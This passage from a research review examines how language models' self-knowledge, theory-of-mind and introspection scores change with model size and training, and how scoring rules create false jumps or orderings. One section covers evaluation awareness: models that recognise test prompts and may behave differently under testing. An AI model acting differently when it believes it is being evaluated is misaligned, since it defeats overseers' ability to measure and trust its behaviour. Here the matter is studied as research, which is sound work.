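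After training that included replaced values, the models reported both natural and replaced values well, but this ability didn't extend to neurons or layers missing from the training. A test can therefore catch causal bypass, where the report doesn't depend on the state itself, by changing the state and checking whether the report changes with it.

### Model size, with and without training on the test

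Concept injection changes a model's internal state, but that change can affect the model's answer without the model detecting it. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B lean towards "yes" whatever the question. The shift was as large when the model was asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese as when it was asked whether it had detected a thought. The two shifts correlated at .999 across 40 settings, so the yes-or-no test measured only this bias in that model.

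The researchers therefore used two tests in which a bias towards "yes" can't raise the score. In one, the model has to identify which of several sentences received an injection. In the other, it has to identify which of two sentences received the stronger one. They tested three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and three Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. On the strength comparison with abstract concepts, the Gemma models scored about 85, 90 and 95 per cent in order of size, where guessing would score 50. Across all the tests, larger models generally did better, but not in every case. The largest Gemma model is also hard to rank by size, because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time.

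These are each model's scores at its best layer and strength. Averages over many settings give a different picture, as the sentence test shows for Llama:

| Llama model | Untrained, best setting, five sentences | Untrained, average, ten sentences | Trained on the test, average, ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |
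| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Without training, larger models do better, but their average scores are close to chance. The best scores are also unstable, since both the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models reached 100 per cent at their best setting with ten sentences, which should make the task harder.

Training on the sentence test reversed the ranking by size, and the smallest model scored well above the others, at 60.6 per cent. Because the models had practised the same task, this score shows what the smallest model could learn, not what it could do without training. Hahami and colleagues found that training also helped with the strength comparison, which the models hadn't practised, but the smallest model's average rose from 30 to only 52 per cent, about the level of guessing.

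Finding the altered sentence may not require much introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B with nine sentences. Early in training, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the model's activations 98 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. The classifier did better than chance even before training, when the model's parameters were random. The information is therefore easy to extract, and the model only has to learn to use it.

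By the end of general training, the model answered correctly 90 per cent of the time, with no post-training or practice on the task. This is consistent with the finding that yes-or-no detection appears only after preference training, because choosing among nine sentences never requires the model to say that nothing happened. Accuracy fell to 38 per cent when the researchers added the pattern at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

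Training a model only on a behaviour can also lead it to report its own internal states accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about, for example, the noise and price of a washing machine. The training did not include describing those preferences. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but in this comparison only the largest began to describe the preferences accurately.

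In a separate run, the largest model made good choices long before it could describe its preferences accurately. Between two checkpoints, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences rose from .82 to .92, while the correlation between its descriptions and its choices rose from .25 to .83. The preferences also came to depend on earlier layers, where other parts of the model could perhaps use them to produce a description.

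The researchers tested this explanation by training only the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to describe its preferences. The model then described them much more accurately, so size may matter partly because it affects where a model stores what it has learned.

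## Tests repeated across model sizes and training checkpoints

Atkinson and colleagues saved copies of their model during training. Without these copies, they could not have known that it made good choices before it could describe its preferences. Most comparisons of models lack such copies, and often can't separate the effect of size from the effects of the amount of training text, release date or post-training. A few studies have repeated the same test on several sizes of model and on checkpoints from their training. Neither these studies nor the broad benchmarks of finished models fitted a Guttman scale or a Rasch model to the answers, so what we know about order comes from average scores.

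### Following a story and following a belief

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied two families of open models. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in their main training stage. The Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The researchers tested checkpoints throughout training, with more from the early stages.

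The test used 192 short passages based on 12 stories. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The model passes if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge". Like the five-step scale for children, these tasks test understanding of other people's minds, so they provide only indirect evidence about self-knowledge.

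None of the Pythia models did better than chance overall, not even the one with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't either, although it was trained on more than ten times as much text as any Pythia model and slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. Improvement therefore took both a large enough model and enough training text.

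Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on, so comparing the two families doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The late improvement within single OLMo 2 models is better evidence that the amount matters, since size and design stay fixed. But part of that improvement may come from the smaller weight adjustments typical of late training.

The researchers also tested whether models had followed the story by asking where the wine was at the start and at the end, who first put it away, and who moved it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the two location questions rose earlier than accuracy on beliefs, and generally went higher. We would expect this order, because a model can't reliably predict where David will look without tracking where he left the wine.

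The questions about people didn't fit the order. The model tended to name Marta both when asked who moved the wine and when asked who first put it away, so its good score on the first question is weak evidence that it had kept track of who did what. It could often say where David would look, yet it couldn't say that David had put the wine there. If the story questions were the lower steps of a battery, this model would have passed a higher step while failing a lower one.

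It also made mistakes about Marta's beliefs. When asked where Marta "thinks" the wine is, it favoured the garage, even though she had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It favoured the garage more strongly when David was mistaken, as if it had confused the two characters' beliefs.

Rivière and colleagues followed only one training run for each size and compared average scores across passages. To test a fixed order, they would have needed to check whether the model ever passed the belief question on a passage where it failed the location question.

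### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models. They also tested 50 checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models, including one with 32 billion parameters. They searched OLMo 2's training text and found none of the passages in it, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The table shows the percentage correct at the end of general training, before post-training:

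| David's belief and the final sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

Larger models did better when David was mistaken and mostly worse when he was right. Young children, by contrast, find false beliefs harder than true ones. The researchers' explanation for the models' results is that people tend to say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right. A model trained on a lot of text may therefore treat "David thinks" as a sign that David is mistaken.

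With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the wine's first location in 94 per cent of the passages where David was mistaken and in 81 per cent of those where he wasn't. On a battery with only false-belief tasks, it would therefore score 94 per cent, which is close to perfect. The difference between the two rates, about 13 points, is a better measure of whether its answers depend on what David believes. From the smallest model to the largest, the differences are 4, 25, 13 and 33 points with "thinks", and 2, 4, 44 and 58 with "goes to get". With one exception, the answers of larger models do seem to depend more on David's beliefs. The fall in true-belief scores comes from a growing tendency to choose the first location.

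In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, too, grammar developed long before belief reasoning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the model scored above 80 per cent on a grammar test after 0.05 per cent of the training text, and better than chance on false-belief tests after 12.5 per cent. They describe this as about 25 times as much text, but the percentages imply 250 times, so the size of the gap is uncertain. False-belief scores also rose and fell during training, so the point at which the ability "appears" depends on the threshold.

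Post-training made the smaller OLMo 2 models somewhat better on false-belief tests and the largest one worse on true-belief tests. The statistical analysis across all 17 models separated the effect of size from that of post-training type and allowed for differences between families, but it didn't separate out the effects of the amount of training text or the release date.

Researchers have argued about such tests since 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that large language models could solve false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories made models fail questions they had answered correctly, which suggested that the models had learned the usual form of the story. In the OLMo 2 results, sensitivity to beliefs grows with size and training, as Kosinski's view would predict, but changing a verb can still reverse the answer, which fits Ullman's criticism.

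### Internal signals of what a model can recall

A model might carry information about its own knowledge before it answers anything. Researchers look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(known) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

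Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples, without changing the model, then test the probe on new examples.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, used statements about films, footballers, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled a fact "known" if the correct next token was among the model's 500 most probable, and "forgotten" if it was in the least probable 30 per cent. A longer answer got whichever label applied to more of its tokens. The standard for "known" is generous, because a model can meet it and still give a wrong answer. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any of the answer.

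| Pythia model | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | .551 |
| 1.4 billion | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 | .842 |
| 6.9 billion | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 | .857 |
| 12 billion | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 | .846 |

The probe's gain over the baseline rises steadily with model size because the baseline falls, not because the probe becomes more accurate. Tamoyan and colleagues nonetheless take the gain as a sign that larger models represent their own knowledge more robustly. The baseline appears to be the score for always answering "forgotten", the more common label, and it falls because larger models know more of the facts. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen known fact a higher score than a forgotten one, so guessing gives .5 and the result doesn't depend on how common each label is. The AUC is much higher at 1.4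 billion parameters than at 70 million, then stays flat. Without results for sizes in between, we can't tell whether the change was sudden.

This comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well, because the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text and had no post-training. But other differences between model families can matter more than size. A Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of .896, higher than any Pythia model, and one with 9 billion reached .903.

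The researchers also tested checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The probe found no signal before training began, but one appeared early in training and soon levelled off. They didn't track a second ability, so the results can't show whether abilities appear in a particular order.

The probe shows that someone with access to the activations could predict whether the model will recall a fact, but not that the model itself makes this prediction. Models probably recall the directors of famous films more easily, so the probe may only be detecting how famous a film is, and a program given only the title might do nearly as well. Even if the signal concerns the model's own memory, the model may never use it, or may use it to choose an answer but be unable to describe it, particularly if the model has had no post-training.

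Researchers can test whether the model uses the signal by altering it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, for instance whether it declines a question it would otherwise have answered. Tamoyan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the model create or use the signal. Until someone finds out, the probe result belongs on a separate scale from tests in which researchers ask the model what it knows.

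### Broad benchmarks

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large collection of questions about what a language model is and what circumstances it is in. Later studies have reused several of its categories:

- **Human defaults** tests whether a model answers as if it were a person, for example by saying that it needs three meals a day.
- **Influence** asks what the model can and can't affect, such as whether this conversation will change how it responds in future.
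- **Self-recognition** asks it to pick out its own continuation of a passage from a person's.
- **Stages** shows it a text and asks whether such a text would come from training, testing or ordinary use.

*AwarenessBench* adapts all four categories and adds many other tests, bringing the total to 14,381 samples covering 15 abilities. It groups the abilities into metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, and weights the four groups equally. On a test that combines human defaults with influence, the 18 models averaged about 81 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Post-training often teaches models to say that they have no body, so this result may mostly show that the models learned what their developers told them.

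Total scores ran from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. The researchers report that larger and more advanced models tend to do better, but those two descriptions overlap. Ten of the 18 are commercial models, for which developers rarely publish a size, and the newest models also tend to have more elaborate post-training. Some pairs within a family allow a closer comparison. The scores below appear to cover only the 11 abilities that the researchers also tested in people:

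| Difference between the two models | First | Second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: Qwen3, 8 and 235 billion | 37.8 | 44.2 | +6.3 |
| Size: GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion | 46.6 | 48.8 | +2.2 |
| Reasoning: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3 | 61.2 | +14.9 |
| Reasoning: GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5 Thinking | 46.0 | 59.6 | +13.6 |
| Reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 50.9 | 50.1 | −0.8 |

The two models in each size comparison came out together, so release date can't explain the difference. Both gains from size are smaller than the gains of the DeepSeek and GPT-5 reasoning models over their counterparts. But switching on written reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no difference. The larger gains may therefore come more from how developers trained the reasoning models than from the chance to reason before answering.

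General knowledge can raise a model's score on one of the self-awareness tests. The model answers a difficult question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it could answer that question. It gets credit for being right and saying yes, or for being wrong and saying no. A model that always said yes would therefore get a score equal to its accuracy on the questions, so learning more science would make it appear to know itself better. If it always said no, its score would fall as it learned more.

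Scores varied more between models in each of the four groups (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than overall (6.5). The researchers take this as a reason to report abilities separately. But an average usually varies less than the scores that go into it, because a model's high and low results partly cancel out. If the four groups varied about equally, these figures would imply an average correlation between them of very roughly .5, which is a fairly strong common tendency.

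The results for individual abilities are a better reason for caution. Correlations between pairs of abilities ranged from −.70 to .91. Two abilities tended to get worse as the total score rose: listing which facts a model had used to solve a problem, and giving consistent answers to questions such as its favourite flower. The researchers didn't test whether the abilities appear in a fixed order. With only 18 models the correlations are imprecise, but large negative correlations are hard to reconcile with a scale on which each ability builds on the ones before it.

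### Rating models by stages of adult development

*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) used the psychologist Robert Kegan's stage theory, which describes five ways people make sense of their experience. At stage 3, other people's expectations shape a person's identity. At stage 4, people judge those expectations by their own values, and at stage 5 they can hold several value systems in mind at once. The researchers wrote 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...", and had 29 models complete them.

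Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each model's answers three times, with no human raters. It rated GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2 and most current leading models between stage 4 and the transition to stage 5. Leading models averaged 3.97 and compact ones 3.55. Newer models also scored higher, and in a statistical analysis, release date and model type together explained 70 per cent of the variation. Model type is only a rough stand-in for size, and the study didn't separate the effects of training data or post-training.

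Xiao and colleagues deny that models have human developmental stages, and describe the ratings as a way to compare the structure of texts. The ratings also depend on who assigns them. When AI models rated answers from 83 people, they matched the human raters' label 46 per cent of the time and came within half a stage 83 per cent of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that ratings tend to correlate with education and verbal ability. Newer models may score higher simply because they write more nuanced sentences.

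These ratings can't reveal a developmental order either, because the rater placed each set of answers on Kegan's scale, which is already ordered. To look for a sequence, researchers would have to rate checkpoints of one model with a method that could detect a skipped stage.

### Recognising a test

More studies have compared model sizes on a narrower ability, which is telling whether a prompt comes from a test or ordinary use. This is knowledge of the model's circumstances more than of the model itself. It also matters for every other test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

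*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the ability to recognize tests grows with model size, following a power law from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, then applied them to the stages questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training. Their appendix shows that the signal in Qwen didn't grow with size, so the main analysis makes the law look more general than it is.

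Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such law. The study used the same 400 questions for the probes and for asking models directly whether each prompt came from a test:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | .71 | 56% |
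| | 1.5 | .79 | 49% |
| | 3 | .79 | 48% |
| | 7 | .69 | 59% |
| | 14 | .75 | 62% |
| | 32 | .73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | .76 | 77% |
| | 9 | .66 | 61% |
| | 27 | .59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | .87 | 51% |
| | 3 | .69 | 52% |

Guessing would give an AUC of .5 and 50 per cent correct. As model size increases, Qwen's results go up and down, and Gemma's get steadily worse. The Llama model with the strongest probe signal of all did no better than guessing when asked, although it gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the questions. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the questions and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

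Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. The power-law study scored probes by how far their AUC was from .5, so a probe that sorts prompts the wrong way round can still score well. It is also unclear how much we can learn about awareness from the probes. In the two largest Qwen models, they worked best in the first few layers, where a model has done little more than look up the words. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more abstractly. A simpler possibility is that the probes detect differences in wording between the two kinds of prompt.

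Models of different sizes also give different reasons for their answers. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models under 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial details such as made-up names. In models of around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60 per cent, while about 35 per cent concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. Models might learn to notice format before they learn to infer purpose. But the study compared separate finished models, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

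In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before post-training and after each of three post-training stages. Probes could already distinguish tests from ordinary conversations before post-training. Their performance improved after the models were trained on example conversations, then changed little. The models rarely mentioned being tested. The share of the larger model's replies with even a weak hint of it rose from 0.9 to 6.1 per cent across the four versions, but almost none mentioned it explicitly.

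The probe also failed to predict which replies would contain a hint. Across six models, its scores correlated with the hints at less than .19, mostly no better than a random direction in the activations would. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "test" side, however, models mentioned testing more often. This shows that the signal can affect what a model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the signal, since adding the pattern for "bread" can also make a model talk about bread when it hasn't detected anything.

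Leading commercial models may be much more willing to say they suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that 12 models could all distinguish tests from real use, with AUCs above .75. It also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of stated test awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent over training. That report follows one model through training and doesn't compare model sizes, and the rate depends on which tests the developer chose.

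Saying that a prompt is a test is also different from acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. If so, whether a model mentions a test may not show whether the test changed its behaviour.

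## How scoring can create a false jump or a false order

Changing the pass mark changed when false-belief reasoning seemed to appear in the OLMo 2 checkpoints. The same problem underlies a dispute over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. This matters for a graded battery because a scoring rule that makes one ability seem to appear suddenly can make several seem to appear in order. A metric artifact is a jump, plateau or ordering that comes from the scoring rather than the ability.

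### Abilities that seemed to appear at a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models do no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones do much better. On a test of short sums, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion, so the size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family.

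One ability on their list concerns self-knowledge. In a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, Anthropic's models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was right. This gave better results than a more standard measure of confidence only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. But such a lead can appear at a particular size even if both methods improve smoothly as models grow.

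Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might explain some of the jumps. They checked six tasks using the models' loss, which is low when a model gives the correct text a high probability. Loss had already improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where a model only had to choose between options.

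### Ten steps that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰, and the average number of wrong steps is 10 × (1 − p):

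| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last two improvements in the first column are about the same size, but the earlier one adds 24 points to the all-or-nothing score and the later one adds 55. Below 0.80, a model can improve a great deal while this score barely moves. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't independent. If a model's errors tend to occur together, it will get all ten steps right more often than p¹⁰ implies, and the curve will be less steep.

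They tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also added more questions and found that even the smallest model gave completely correct answers more often than chance would predict.

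Multiple-choice scoring creates jumps in another way. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a fail into a pass. LaMDA models had shown jumps on some tasks under this rule, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.

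More than 92 per cent of the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, occurred under one of these two kinds of scoring. Only models whose answers were available could be rescored, so it's unclear whether all of those jumps would disappear under a different score.

### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested checkpoints during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss on the training text fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss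 fell to about 2.2.

On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous score, the probability of the right answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argued that this needn't mean the models were getting better at the task. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.25 and a single wrong option 0.75. Its Brier score is 1.125. If it spreads the 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options, its score improves to 0.75, although the probability of the right answer is still 0.25.

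Models of different sizes did about equally well when they had the same loss. So a test that seems to measure the effect of size may instead measure how well a model has learned its training text, which also depends on how much text it has seen. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training mixture, because loss depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

Loss can also show the order in which abilities appear. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied small models trained to recall and continue sequences of numbers. Larger models learned each ability after fewer training examples, but the abilities appeared at similar losses in nearly all sizes. One began to appear at a loss just above 0.1 and another at about 0.065, so the first came earlier in training whatever the model's size. A graded battery needs this kind of result, although the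 task was artificial and unrelated to self-knowledge.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Most studies of model size train one model per size. A model's random seed, which sets its starting parameters and often the order of its training data, can determine whether it learns a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed.

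In the run that Baherwani and colleagues show in detail, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The answer was a single token, so the jump can't come from requiring many correct steps. It could still come partly from measuring probability instead of loss, since a steady fall in loss from 5 to 1 raises the probability of the right token from under 1 per cent to 37 per cent.

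The better evidence comes from an experiment on the model's internals. The researchers copied attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could. This suggests a real change in how the model worked, at least on the single prompts they studied.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used many more seeds. They took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its last part, and trained it further on news text and some multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times with different seeds. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, the results split into two groups. One scored close to zero because the models didn't give a valid answer, while the other did at least as well as guessing.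 The split remained when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test found that a single cluster would produce such a pattern less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

A similar model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably scored around chance or better. Anyone who had trained one model of each size might have seen a jump, but much of it would have come from learning to answer in the required format rather than from knowing more. The same could happen on a test of self-knowledge, particularly with models that haven't gone through post-training.

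Zhao and colleagues conclude that the chance of learning a skill can rise gradually with model size even though each model either learns it or doesn't. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds per size, and tested them on longer numbers. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. But the split between good and bad runs appeared abruptly, at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. Some minimum size seems to be necessary, and a study with one run per size could easily overestimate it.

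Chance can also produce a consistent order. Suppose two abilities are equally likely to come first in any run, and a researcher trains one model at each of three sizes. All three models will show the same order a quarter of the time.

### How well scores can be predicted

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that finer scoring isn't always enough to predict from small models how large ones will do. On a science benchmark, they measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with the amount of computation used in training. The correlation was above .75 for about 90 per cent of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer, but for only 40 per cent when the score compared the right answer only with the wrong options listed. The correlations were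 weaker still for accuracy, and using the Brier score didn't help. These last three scores depend on how much probability the model gives to the few wrong answers listed, which can go up or down as models grow.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. By contrast, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to make the prediction. They used this formula:

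−log(accuracy) = A ÷ Cᵅ

Here C is the amount of training computation, and A and α are constants that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. For these predictions, Krajewski and colleagues used models of one design with a fixed ratio of text to parameters, and they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their success shows that scores can be predictable once a model is clearly above chance. But to put abilities in order, researchers need to know when each one first rises above chance, and a formula fitted this way is little help in finding that point.

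Later methods use more information than the final score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each next token in solutions written by experts. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps, so this method can distinguish between models that all score zero. It roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold increase in computation.

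A small model may also fail because its developers chose poor training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with many combinations of settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). Only 8 per cent of combinations brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28 per cent for one with 134 million. The researchers couldn't reliably detect the relationship between size and loss when they tried 16 or fewer combinations per size. Their models were far smaller than those in most self-knowledge tests, so it isn't clear how much the problem affects those tests.

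### One skill that looks like three

The arithmetic that produces a false jump can also produce a false order. Suppose a researcher uses three milestones to test a single skill, such as telling one's own messages from a user's. The first milestone has one question, the second has three and the third has five. All the questions are equally hard, and a model passes a milestone only if it answers every question in it correctly.

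| Accuracy on each question | Passes one question | Passes all three | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 0.89 | 89% | 70% | 56% |
| 0.93 | 93% | 80% | 70% |

If the researcher counts a milestone as reached at a 70 per cent pass rate, a model needs an accuracy of 0.70 for the first, 0.89 for the second and 0.93 for the third. As models improve, the milestones will always appear in that order, even though they all test the same skill.

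Guttman scaling wouldn't reveal the mistake of treating the three steps as different abilities. If a model with an accuracy of 0.80 took the three tests repeatedly, about 74 per cent of its results would fit the ladder exactly. Green's index corrects for such chance agreement, but it would still be above zero in a group of models of varying ability, because the better ones would tend to pass more milestones. The scale would still rank the models correctly.

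Real tests can also differ in how many conditions a reply must meet to pass. Lindsey's concept-injection test requires several at once. If smaller models pass a simpler yes-or-no test but only larger ones pass Lindsey's, the extra conditions may explain the difference.

### Guessing, floors, ceilings and averages

Unequal guessing rates can create an order even when every test has the same number of questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions on each test and guesses the rest. It will score 70 per cent with two options, 55 per cent with four and about 40 per cent if it has to write its own answer. Krajewski and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

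corrected score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (1 − guessing score)

After correction for guessing, all three scores become 40 per cent. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A similar correction for the diverse-beliefs and knowledge-access tasks makes the same assumption about children. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the guessing score from ten very small models instead of calculating it from the number of options.

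A test with few questions can make a weak ability look like no ability. A model that gets each of five steps right half the time will get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. On a 50-question test that credits only perfect answers, it has a one-in-five chance of scoring zero. Two abilities may also seem to appear together because both tests were too hard to detect them earlier. Partial credit helps, and some of MirrorBench's four metrics give it by measuring how close the hand came to the mark.

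Mistakes in a test's answer key limit how well any model can score. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will pass a milestone that requires all five answers to be marked correct only 77 per cent of the time. A researcher who sets the pass mark at 80 per cent would conclude that no model ever reaches the milestone.

Averages over different models can suggest an order that many of them don't follow. In ten training runs, for example, six might learn ability A at the first checkpoint and four at the third, while all ten learn ability B at the second. The average for A would start to rise before the average for B, even though four runs learned B first. Comparing finished models from different developers makes this problem worse.

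### Real changes that a smooth score hides

Replacing every pass-or-fail score with a smooth one can hide real jumps. If a model learns a hundred small skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average performance will improve smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such sudden changes in a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by when their loss fell, the groups corresponded to positions in the answer, such as the tens or the hundreds. To find the skill of carrying a digit, they also had to separate the loss by which direction in the model's parameters caused the change. A method that searches for sudden changes may find some by chance, but it is reassuring that these groups matched skills that addition requires.

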